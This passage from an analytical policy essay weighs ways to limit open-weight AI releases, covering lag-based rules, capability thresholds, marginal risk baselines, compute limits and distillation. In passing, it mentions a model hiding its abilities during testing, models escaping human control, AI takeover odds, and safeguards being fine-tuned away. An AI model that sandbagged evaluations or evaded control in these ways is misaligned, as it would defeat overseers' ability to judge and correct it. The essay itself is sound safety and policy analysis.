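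AISI regards the networks as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has only a few networks. Also, a model may stall because it can't hack a particular machine or because it loses track of a long plan, and the results don't distinguish the two. Still, a serious attack is a long task, so the longer lag may be more relevant. In *Import AI 465*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark read this lag as a sign that open-weight models can look strong on the surface while generalising less well.

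There are other reasons the lag may be shorter for an attacker than the study suggests. AISI did little to get the best out of the open-weight models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them. They also cost less to run. At list prices, a full-length run on a network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so an attacker could make dozens of attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus.

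Z.AI had released GLM-5.3 by October. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) rated it level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. This lag looks longer than the one AISI found, but *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes it as counted back from October, so it seems to include the weeks between GLM-5.3's release and then.

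### Why the estimates differ

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of test questions. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks, 8 of which have private questions. Open models trailed by roughly four to six months on the public benchmarks and eight to ten on the private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, and Epoch AI suspects that developers of open-weight models do this more.

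| Source | What the tests measured | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4, or 6 with the stricter match |
| AISI, July 2026 | Narrow hacking tasks | 4 to 5 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Attacks on simulated networks | Nearly 7 for the better model |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 3, or 2 at release |
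| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |

Estimates for a single model can vary just as much. Kimi K3 was about three months behind at release by Raschka's measure, but in *On Kimi K3* the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put it at least four months behind, with six as his best guess. He noted that Moonshot had run every benchmark at maximum effort, and he thought distillation from Anthropic's models had helped the scores more than it would help in practical work. The gap was clearer in British and American government tests of the model's hacking ability. According to the news site The Decoder, those tests used real flaws in the Chrome browser, and Kimi K3 could not achieve the hardest levels of exploit.

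A rule also has to specify which closed models count. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave access only to selected defenders. Raschka counts only publicly available models, so his method would not measure the lag from a model like that. Including it would make the measured lag of later open-weight models longer. Companies may have even stronger models that they haven't announced, which outsiders can't include.

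These choices could determine whether a law covers a given model. In early 2026, the typical leading open-weight model was well under six months behind the leading model by Epoch's main method and about six months behind by the stricter one, so a six-month limit would clearly cover it only under the main method. A relative limit would also give developers a reason to score lower. High scores now attract customers, but under such a rule a slightly lower score could allow an earlier release. The regulator would need to run its own tests and try hard to draw out each model's best performance.

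### Time for defenders

The strongest argument for a limit in months is that it gives people time to prepare. AISI describes the lag as "preparation time", in which defenders can use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers have similarly capable models without safeguards.

Mythos Preview is the clearest example so far. According to Fasano and colleagues, it was the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Defenders with early access used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months after Mythos Preview was announced, GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits, and anyone could download it. No rule set that interval, which was how long Z.AI took to catch up. The next interval could be shorter, but a limit in months would guarantee a minimum.

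After a flaw is found, however, developers must still write a fix and users must install it. Publishing the fix can help attackers in the meantime. A report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working exploits after Mozilla had published the code but before users received the update. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A sensible minimum would therefore depend on how quickly defenders in each field can act. Software companies can often fix a flaw within weeks, so six months is a useful head start for a browser. It is too short to be useful against a new pathogen, since preparing for one may mean developing a vaccine and building the factories to make it.

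Supporters can also point out that the harm to open development is limited, because researchers and small companies would eventually get every model, which they would not under a permanent cap. But their models would always be months out of date, and a company that makes its money from the newest open-weight model might go out of business while waiting.

### A dangerous model that becomes legal to publish

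The main objection is that a relative limit only delays the spread of a dangerous capability. Suppose that in January the leading closed model becomes able to guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, and that in May an open-weight developer matches it. A six-month rule blocks publication until July, when the developer may release the weights even though the model is as dangerous as it was in May and there is still no vaccine. If the limit is instead relative to the leading model's training compute, the developer may publish once somebody completes a large enough training run.

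The rule can also be too strict. Some model always leads, so a relative limit restricts the models nearest to it even if none of them could do serious harm. A government concerned only about danger would have no reason to restrict them.

A given number of months also doesn't correspond to a fixed difference in capability. Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means they can handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74 times as long as open models can. If the doubling time fell to three months, the same lag would mean a ratio of about 2.8. Mowshowitz makes the same point about Kimi K3 when he says that "the months are denser now". With the same lag, faster progress would give defenders a larger advantage in capability but the same amount of time to use it.

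If the leading companies stop developing new models, a limit based on the largest training run stays where it is. Under a six-month rule, open-weight developers can catch up and publish models equal to the leader's once six months have passed. A limit in months therefore works poorly with a pause in development unless the pause also covers open-weight developers.

A pause that freezes everyone at the current frontier has a related weakness, because it sets the permitted level wherever the leader happens to be, and that might already be close to danger. Strong models also help researchers build their successors, so each further step may take less time than the one before. Some advocates of a pause argue that what matters is how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from the best permitted model to a gravely dangerous one. They take the idea from the 2015 nuclear agreement with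 Iran, which aimed to keep that country at least a year away from a bomb. For AI, they want a gap of at least two to three years, even if companies have to destroy the weights of their strongest models. They would lower the permitted level if someone leaked a more efficient training method.

Published weights limit how far governments could go in this direction. Governments can make a company delete a closed model, but anyone breaking the pause could start from the best open-weight model. Suppose the leading model is a year away from a gravely dangerous one, and an open-weight model is six months behind the leader. If progress is steady, the open-weight model is 18 months away from being gravely dangerous. That would satisfy a six-month relative limit, but it is less than these advocates would accept. Their standard is harder to apply, because testers can compare two existing models but must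 guess how far either is from one that nobody has built.

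## How would a limit on dangerous capabilities work?

A capability limit is based on how much a model could help cause serious harm, regardless of its training compute or rank, so someone has to specify how much help is too much. AI companies have set most of these limits so far, in voluntary policies designed mainly for closed models.

### What a threshold specifies

A threshold must specify a kind of harm, who the model helps, how much it helps them, and what test result counts as crossing it. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the biology threshold called High if it can give "novice" actors meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with what they could do with 2021 tools.

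The rule covers only known threats, so newly designed pathogens fall under a higher threshold, called Critical. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant field, so help that only a professional virologist could use doesn't count. Because the comparison is with 2021, a model adds nothing if it only repeats what a determined person could have found online that year, even if its answers look alarming.

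The test result is less definite. Nobody can ask volunteers to build a weapon, so OpenAI uses automated tests of related skills, such as troubleshooting laboratory work. The tests cover five stages of making and using a weapon, from the first idea to the release of the agent. OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" for the scores in advance, but a model that scores above this threshold has not automatically crossed the real one. An internal committee weighs all the evidence and can ask for more, including laboratory studies, before it makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership. The company that wants to release the model therefore also judges what counts as "meaningful".

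Whether a model exceeds the limit can depend on who is assumed to be using it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one threshold for people with something like an undergraduate science degree and another for a well-funded team that includes recent PhDs. The team's threshold depends on whether the model can replace a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds, in developing a new weapon at least as deadly as COVID-19. A model that explains standard laboratory methods might help the first group a great deal but barely help the team.

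A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them, at every level of severity and without human intervention. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a broad goal. The High threshold, which is lower, covers automated attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or automated discovery and exploitation of flaws that would be useful in real operations.

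OpenAI had to apply the Critical threshold in August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached that level. The company tightened security and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the new requirements. "Cannot rule out" is a demanding standard because the developer must show that a model is below the threshold. A government could instead block a release only when testers had shown that the model was above it. Testers will be unable to show either for many models, so the choice of standard could matter as much as the wording of the threshold.

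Some companies set a numerical limit. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), xAI required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry before it could be deployed. This limit is precise, but it measures how often the model refuses, and anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. OpenAI tests versions of its models that hardly ever refuse, and its policy calls for fine-tuning during the tests if the company plans to release the weights. A capability limit on open weights makes little sense without worst-case testing, which means testing a model after modifying it as a capable attacker might.

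A threshold also affects open-weight models differently. OpenAI can sell access to a model that has reached High once it has added strong enough safeguards. A developer publishing weights can't add safeguards of that kind, so it would have to withhold a model that reaches the same threshold. Tse and colleagues want a lower threshold for open weights, since a release reaches every kind of user at once. They would also let the threshold depend on how well a society can protect itself, for example by making DNA suppliers screen their orders. But people everywhere can download the weights, so for a contagious pathogen the countries with the weakest protections matter most.

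### Four positions on where to draw the line

Anthropic did not sign the industry letter of July 2026, and some people accused it of wanting to ban its open competitors. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In the statement, which Anthropic published, he denied that the company had ever advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He thought that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about terrorists or criminals, because they are unlikely to be operating as legitimate American businesses.

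Amodei wants governments to require tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed and from any country. Alignment risk is the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. He would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. He rejects the letter's assumption that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. His main example is biology, where a strong model might let someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while defending against it would take years even in the best case.

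His statement does not define "sufficiently capable" or specify which test results would stop a release. Defining "sufficiently capable" is difficult because someone has to decide which models to test before knowing the results, presumably by looking at training compute or general benchmarks. A capability limit that exempts weaker models therefore relies on a compute or benchmark threshold, and misses any dangerous model that falls below it.

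In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a more specific prohibition, an international agreement against releasing the weights of models above certain capability levels, such as that of an expert virologist. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They think publicly releasing weights that can help create weapons of mass destruction may be far worse than having a rival superpower steal them, because terrorists are much more likely than states to make biological weapons. They expect rival governments to see a shared interest in such an agreement, as they did with the Biological Weapons Convention.

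A limit set at "expert-level virologist" could refer to an exam score or to the ability to do a virologist's work. By mid-2025 several closed models, including OpenAI's o3, had outscored expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems. If the exam is the standard, those models had already exceeded the limit. It was much less certain that they could guide an amateur to a working weapon. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI systems under human control, put the chance that o3 was above the companies' own thresholds at perhaps 35%, assuming someone used it as effectively as possible.

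Greenblatt estimates the harm from publishing the weights of models that can significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. This is nearly the same as Anthropic's threshold for helping science graduates. He estimates that publishing the weights would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year on average than if only well-protected closed models had this ability. Most of those deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people. He thinks the yearly chance of one would rise by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. A rise of 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching his total would require a rise of about 0.33 points or some allowance for much deadlier pandemics. He stresses that the figure is very uncertain.

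Even so, he thinks the benefits probably outweigh the deaths. He thinks there is a roughly 30% chance that AI systems eventually take over, and he expects open weights to reduce it a little by helping outside researchers study safety and showing the public what AI can do. He calls such a release "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain and would not campaign for it, but he also thinks people worried about AI takeover should not campaign against it. A commenter objected that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's largest open models and mostly worked with small ones. If that is still true, publishing only small models would keep most of the benefit with much less risk.

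Greenblatt sets his own threshold higher. He thinks open release probably becomes harmful overall once a model can speed up progress in AI methods by about half, or can survive and copy itself without human help. He also thinks the case against release becomes much stronger once models greatly accelerate research on new biological weapons. So two people can agree about what a model can do and how many people it might kill, but still disagree about whether to release it openly.

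*Beyond the Binary* proposes several levels of access instead of a single cutoff. Developers would publish most models openly. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but still had clear scientific value, they could let only vetted researchers download the weights, much as the UK Biobank shares medical data with approved scientists. Other researchers could use a sandbox, a controlled environment for running experiments on a model without obtaining its weights. Developers would have to show that a model is safe before each increase in openness, and government AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds and tests.

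The middle level is the most fragile. If a single approved researcher leaked the weights or had them stolen by hackers, a restricted release would become a public one. A sandbox avoids that problem but allows less research. According to the proposal, some future models may also be too dangerous for any open level, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

### Absolute and marginal limits

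Models that are already public complicate all of these proposals. Suppose a new model can help a novice make a weapon, but an equally helpful one has been available for download for a year. An absolute limit would still block the new model because it depends only on what the model can do. A marginal-risk limit is based on how much danger the release adds to what is already available, so it would probably allow the new model.

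The marginal approach is sensible because blocking an ability that criminals can already get by downloading another model is burdensome and may protect nobody. Added risk is also easier to estimate than total risk, since testers can compare two models without working out the probability of a catastrophe. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends using added risk for dangers that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, but measuring it in absolute numbers rather than percentages, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths means far more deaths than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

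The result depends on the baseline, the situation with which testers compare the new model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. A post-AI baseline rises as more dangerous models are released, while a pre-AI baseline stays fixed. OpenAI's biology threshold uses a pre-AI baseline, always comparing the novice with a novice in 2021, so in practice it works much like an absolute limit.

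If a limit compares each release only with the models already available, the total risk can grow in small steps. In a hypothetical case, the chance of a mass-casualty biological attack is 1% a year without advanced AI, and each new open-weight model raises it by 0.2 percentage points. A rule that allows any release adding up to 0.3 points to the risk from existing models would permit every one of these releases. A rule that keeps the total within 0.5 points of the original 1% would permit the first two and block the third.

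| Release | Yearly risk if developers publish every model so far | Rule with a rising baseline | Rule with a fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.2% | Allows | Allows |
| Second | 1.4% | Allows | Allows |
| Third | 1.6% | Allows | Blocks |
| Tenth | 3.0% | Allows | Blocks |

The rule with a rising baseline would block a model that raised the risk from 1% to 3% in one step, but it would allow ten successive models that together raised it by the same amount. A developer with a large advance could exploit this by publishing several intermediate versions first. Measurement error makes the problem worse, because if each step is smaller than the tests can reliably detect, even honest testers will report no significant change each time.

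With closed models, the baseline can come down again, because a company can improve its filters or withdraw a model. An open-weight release raises the baseline permanently, because published weights stay available. The increase applies in every country, so one careless developer anywhere could make equally dangerous releases acceptable under everyone else's rule.

In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six of thirteen published company policies referred to competitors' models when assessing risk. Meta's policy went furthest, because a model reached its critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that model. Once one public model makes an attack possible, it is hard to see how any later model could meet that condition.

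Williams and colleagues also question whether a second dangerous model adds so little risk. The risk of misuse stays the same only if attackers already know about the first model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two together. They think the last condition is unlikely to hold, because models have different strengths. Switching should be fairly easy between two open-weight models of similar size, so the argument that the second adds little risk is stronger there than when the existing model is open and the new one is a popular hosted service. The argument is weakest for loss of control, because if one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second could roughly double the total chance.

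The forum post *Marginal risk is BS* criticizes marginal risk as an excuse for building dangerous systems. Its example is a badly run virus laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, or about 11% a year. The post argues that the existence of other careless laboratories would not make this risk acceptable. Williams and colleagues point out that biologists do sometimes reason in marginal terms when several laboratories already work with the same virus, but under strict regulation that AI companies don't face.

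Fixed baselines also have a drawback, because a careful developer may hold back while others carry on. The Frontier Model Forum recognises both this problem and the danger of "risk creep" if baselines move. OpenAI tries to avoid both. It may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but only if it has confirmed the facts, admits the change publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stays more protective than the competitor. The last condition means little for open-weight models, since users can remove the safeguards from both developers' models.

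Anthropic once promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. It reasoned that if careful companies pause and careless ones don't, the careless ones set the pace and the world may be less safe. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* had warned that under this kind of reasoning, if companies also count the models they expect competitors to release, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

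Tse and colleagues use the marginal approach to decide how thoroughly to test a model. An open-weight model that exceeds the best closed ones would get the most testing, and one well behind them would get the least. But they also note that small risks from successive releases add up, and they want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. A government could do something similar by allowing small increases over existing models up to a fixed ceiling. It would still have to decide what to do once public models reached the ceiling. Blocking all later models at that level would protect people mainly against attackers who had not found the existing ones, or who would benefit from a slightly better one.

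### Whether mandatory testing is a ban

Critics of mandatory testing suspect that it would amount to a ban on strong open-weight models. After a bad result, the developer of a closed model can add safeguards and keep selling access, but an open-weight developer cannot. The same test result could therefore keep an open-weight model from the public but not a closed one.

Company policies support this reading. For models that could help a science graduate make a weapon, Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer restrict what the model will do, detect abuse quickly and protect the weights from theft. A developer that publishes the weights can't reliably do the first two, and protecting the weights from theft is pointless if anyone may download them. *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks and other critics fear such scrutiny could entrench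 the largest companies.

Amodei replies that people should test whether open models are more dangerous, and whether developers can reduce the danger, rather than decide in advance. He also mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training, which he thinks may make open-weight models safer.

A developer can help a model stay within the limit by removing dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns what an attacker would want to recover. Tse and colleagues report that models trained on filtered data resist malicious fine-tuning far better than models that developers tried to fix after training, with no loss on unrelated tasks. However, an attacker can still give the model the missing documents while using it, and researchers don't yet know exactly which texts produce which abilities. Filtering is also more promising for biology than for hacking, which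 draws on ordinary programming skill. The critics may therefore be right that no practical change would keep a top programming model below a strict cyber threshold.

The effect of a capability limit depends more on what happens when a model fails the tests than on the tests themselves. Z.AI published GLM-5.3 after testing it, although the model's exploits would arguably have put it above OpenAI's High threshold for hacking. That testing was not a ban, because Z.AI decided for itself what result was acceptable. A law that required developers to test their models and publish the results, but let them decide whether to release, would not be a ban either. A law that blocked the open release of every model above a threshold would be a ban on releasing those models openly. Amodei's statement is compatible with both laws. Supporters of the stricter law should admit that it bans certain models, and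 defend it on the grounds that those models are dangerous.

Tse and colleagues propose a middle course with three zones. In the green zone, the developer publishes the weights because the risk is broadly acceptable even if someone maliciously modifies the model. In the yellow zone, it releases the model in stages or gives access only to selected users. In the red zone, it suspends the release.

### Dangers that are not on the list

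A capability limit covers only the harms it lists, and companies' lists differ. METR's comparison of twelve company policies found that biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research were the most common entries. But Meta listed only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, listed only biological threats and hacking. A model that greatly accelerated AI research, or that could escape human control, might pass under either list.

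Tse and colleagues left loss of control out of their list of risks that open release makes worse because they found no substantial evidence that publishing a model increases this risk compared with keeping it closed. They would add it if such evidence appeared. Their claim is only about the effect of openness, so a model could still be dangerous in either form. One reason to doubt the claim is that a company can switch off a hosted model that behaves dangerously, but cannot switch off every copy of a published one. A model might also hide its abilities during testing, so that its developer publishes it by mistake. Greenblatt, however, argues that open weights help researchers learn how to keep AI under control.

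A list of dangerous capabilities can be lengthened, and some companies have added AI research to theirs. OpenAI's first threshold for AI research is a model that helps each of its researchers as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. Its higher threshold is a model that, for several months, cuts the time needed to develop a new generation of AI to a fifth of what it was in 2024. Anthropic's threshold is a model that could replace its entire research staff at up to five times the cost, or a doubling in the pace of AI progress that automation plausibly caused. For a model at OpenAI's first threshold, the company's policy requires only strong protection of the weights, which publishing them would defeat.

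These thresholds are harder to use for a release decision than the one for biology. Only after using a model for some time can a company tell whether it has accelerated the company's own research. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI also depends on use, because it applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have access to sensitive assets. A published model will have thousands of uses that its developer can't foresee. A finding that a model is honest or obedient applies only to the version tested, since users can train the model to behave differently.

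Longer lists also can't include a danger that nobody has thought of, or that nobody can yet measure. OpenAI fully tracks a danger only if it meets five conditions, one of which is that tests can measure it. In its 2025 policy, OpenAI put self-copying models in a separate category for further research because it did not think they met all five. That is reasonable for a company deciding how to spend its testing budget, but a similar condition in a law on open weights would allow a model to be published because scientists had not yet worked out how to test for the harm it might do. A government that took this possibility seriously would also need a compute limit or a relative limit.

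## How well does training compute predict dangerous capability?

A compute limit covers unlisted dangers only if models trained with more compute tend to be more dangerous. They generally are, but the relationship is loose. It has also weakened since 2023 and 2024, when governments adopted the best-known compute thresholds, because developers have found several ways to make a model more capable without a larger main training run.

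### Why more compute has brought more capability

During its main training run, called pre-training, a language model learns to predict text, and the size of its errors is called the loss. More compute lets a developer use more parameters, more text or both, and the loss falls along a fairly smooth curve. A lower loss usually means a more capable model, because predicting the next line of a chemistry solution is easier with some grasp of chemistry.

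*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes a chain in which compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. None of these correlations is perfect. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, and ability has seemed to jump suddenly on others. Risk also depends on how many people want to do harm and how well society can defend itself. These imperfections compound, so if each of the three correlations were 0.8 and nothing else connected compute to risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5 (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

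Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured part of this chain. They compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam in PauseAI's proposal. Ten times as much compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, which would raise a model's score from 50% to about 69%. For the best models, compute accounted for 80–90% of performance, largely because the compute behind the top model had grown almost 5,000-fold. Across all 809 models, it explained only 32% of the variation. Compute is therefore a good guide to who can build the best model, but a much poorer guide to how good other models are, and these include most open-weight releases.

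In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) at the safety organisation FAR.AI tested models on multiple-choice questions that stand in for knowledge useful in biological, chemical and computer attacks. These questions come closer to measuring danger than an exam of general knowledge does. The researchers tested Meta's Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion. On the biology questions, the smallest Llama model got about 55% right and the largest about 85%, compared with 25% for guessing. Scores also rose with size in the other subjects and in the Qwen family.

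Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests. Versions without safeguards complied with as many as 95%, and their knowledge scores hardly changed. An attacker could therefore get more dangerous knowledge out of a larger model.

This is evidence that dangerous capability increases with scale, but only within a family of similar models. A compute limit has to compare models from different developers and years. The questions were also harmless in themselves, and a model that answers them well might still be unable to guide a novice through laboratory work.

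### How fast the compute requirement falls

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁵ FLOP to reach today, and better methods cut the compute needed by two-thirds each year. After two years, the same capability takes about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. About five weeks later, it takes less than 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft, and a developer could train a model with that capability without breaking the limit.

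The threefold rate comes from a 2024 analysis of pre-training between 2012 and 2023. Anson Ho, who led that analysis, now thinks progress is faster. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), his best guess is tenfold a year once later stages of training are included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracked the most efficient models of 2023 to 2025 at each level of ability. The compute needed to reach a given level fell 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how the analysis combined the levels, and the author expected about 20-fold for the following year.

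| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis | FLOP needed after two years | Time to pass under 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of Ho's range | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 years |
| 3-fold | The 2024 analysis | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 years |
| 10-fold | Ho's best guess | 1 × 10²³ | 1 year |
| 20-fold | MIRI's expectation | 2.5 × 10²² | 9 months |
| 50-fold | High end of Ho's range | 4 × 10²¹ | 7 months |

Under Ho's best guess, the limit fails to stop this capability after one year instead of two. The cost also falls. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting chips for 10²⁵ FLOP cost about $7 million. If the compute requirement fell tenfold a year, the same capability would cost about $70,000 two years later, even if chip rental prices stayed the same.

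All these rates are uncertain. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and benchmarks rarely stay useful for long, so each trend may rest on only a few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) points out that naively annualizing that difference would give an improvement of 5¹², or about 240 million-fold, a year. Developers also tune models to the benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is. Some estimates are lower. In 2025, Dario Amodei guessed about fourfold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

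*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) offers some support for a compute limit. It attributes much of the measured progress to a few innovations that save more compute in large training runs than in small ones. In an example Epoch AI gives from the experiments, replacing an older design with the Transformer, the basis of current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and a factor of 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶. If that pattern holds, a limit that kept every training run small would also hold back some of the efficiency gains that could undermine it. But the experiments went no higher than 10¹⁸ FLOP, a millionth of MIRI's limit. Ho also suspects that most of the gains come from better data, which might help small runs just as much.

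### Distillation as a way under the limit

The usual count of a distilled model's compute leaves out the compute used to train its stronger teacher model, so it understates the total needed to produce the distilled model.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) collects benchmark results for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and four smaller Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. The benchmarks include MATH, which contains competition-style math problems, and GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions.

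| Model | Active parameters | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32B | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 14B | 14 billion | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, 7B | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Distilling R1 can take as few as 4 billion tokens. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, that requires 6 × 32 billion × 4 billion ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, not counting the compute Alibaba had already used for pre-training. This is about 1/5,000 of the compute used to train R1, and less than a hundredth of even the strict limit on further training in the MIRI draft, 10²³ FLOP.

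The smallest distilled model kept most of R1's skill at mathematics but scored less than half as high as R1 on GPQA. Distillation seems to transfer a way of reasoning to a small model more easily than a large stock of facts. It might therefore undermine a compute limit sooner for hacking than for biology, where an attacker needs a lot of detailed knowledge. General exams are weak evidence for this, however.

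Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation cuts the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, though probably not tenfold. The reduction can be much larger when a developer wants only one narrow skill, which may be all an attacker needs.

Distillation is a bigger problem for a limit on release than for a ban on training. If governments stopped all large training runs, the only teachers would be existing models, but if they stopped only the publication of large models, companies would keep training stronger closed ones. Anyone with access to a closed model, including the company that made it, could then use its outputs to train a small model and publish that small model legally. A regulator could try to add the teacher's compute to the small model's total, but it would need to know which model was the teacher, and developers who distil a competitor's model without permission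 have a strong reason to hide it.

### Reinforcement learning and compute at the time of use

After pre-training, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training program rewards successful attempts. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, since later training usually took around 1% as much. That advice is now outdated. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on the later training of a smaller model. Epoch AI also finds that since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length, the best score on its capability index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without such training.

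A rule can partly address this by counting every stage of training, as the MIRI draft does. The total would still be harder to interpret, because an operation used for reinforcement learning may add more capability than one used for pre-training. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the early reasoning models improved as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have with ten times the training compute.

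Compute spent when someone uses the model is harder to include. A reasoning model can work on a problem for longer, and a user can ask for many attempts and keep the best. If a model has a 5% chance of writing a working exploit on each independent attempt, 50 attempts give a 92% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92). Repeated attempts work well for hacking, where the attacker can test each exploit by running it. They are much less useful for making a pathogen, where checking each attempt could take weeks of dangerous laboratory work.

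*Beyond Training* (2026) finds that every existing compute threshold counts only the compute used to train a model, not the compute used to run it. For a closed model, officials could ask the company how much compute it allows each customer. The developer of an open-weight model does not know how much compute its users will use. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes one possible safeguard. If a model becomes dangerous only with very heavy use, attackers may need a cluster that is already large enough for governments to monitor.

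### The choice of training data

Two models trained with the same compute can differ greatly in how dangerous they are because their developers chose different data. A developer can filter out texts on pathogens, as the section on capability limits described, so that even a large model knows little about them. A developer can also concentrate on biology. Heim and Koessler report that specialised biological tools, such as programs that predict protein structures, take about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models. They doubt that a compute limit makes sense for these tools, since data quality affects their capabilities much more than compute does, and a limit low enough to catch them would cover a great many laboratories.

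Data can matter a lot for general ability too. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers did. Part of the difference may come from training on carefully prepared synthetic text, as Microsoft did with its Phi models. Training on text that resembles exam questions may also raise exam scores without improving much else.

A model can also be near the top in general ability but well behind in a particular dangerous capability, as Kimi K3 was in hacking. Even if compute predicted general ability perfectly, an estimate of K3's hacking ability based on compute would have been too high.

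### Compute as a first filter

The fullest defence of compute thresholds, by Heim and Koessler, is now dated. They wrote it in 2024, when the largest models had taken between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP to train and reasoning models had barely appeared. Even then, they called compute a crude proxy for capability and "an even cruder proxy" for large-scale harm. They argued that regulators need an easy way to decide which models to look at, and that a compute threshold also spares small developers, who can't afford large training runs.

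They therefore wanted compute to serve as an initial filter. A model above the threshold would trigger notification, testing and perhaps some precautions. The test results would then determine what the developer had to do, and the developer could drop any precautions that proved unnecessary. High compute alone would never be enough to keep a model from the public permanently.

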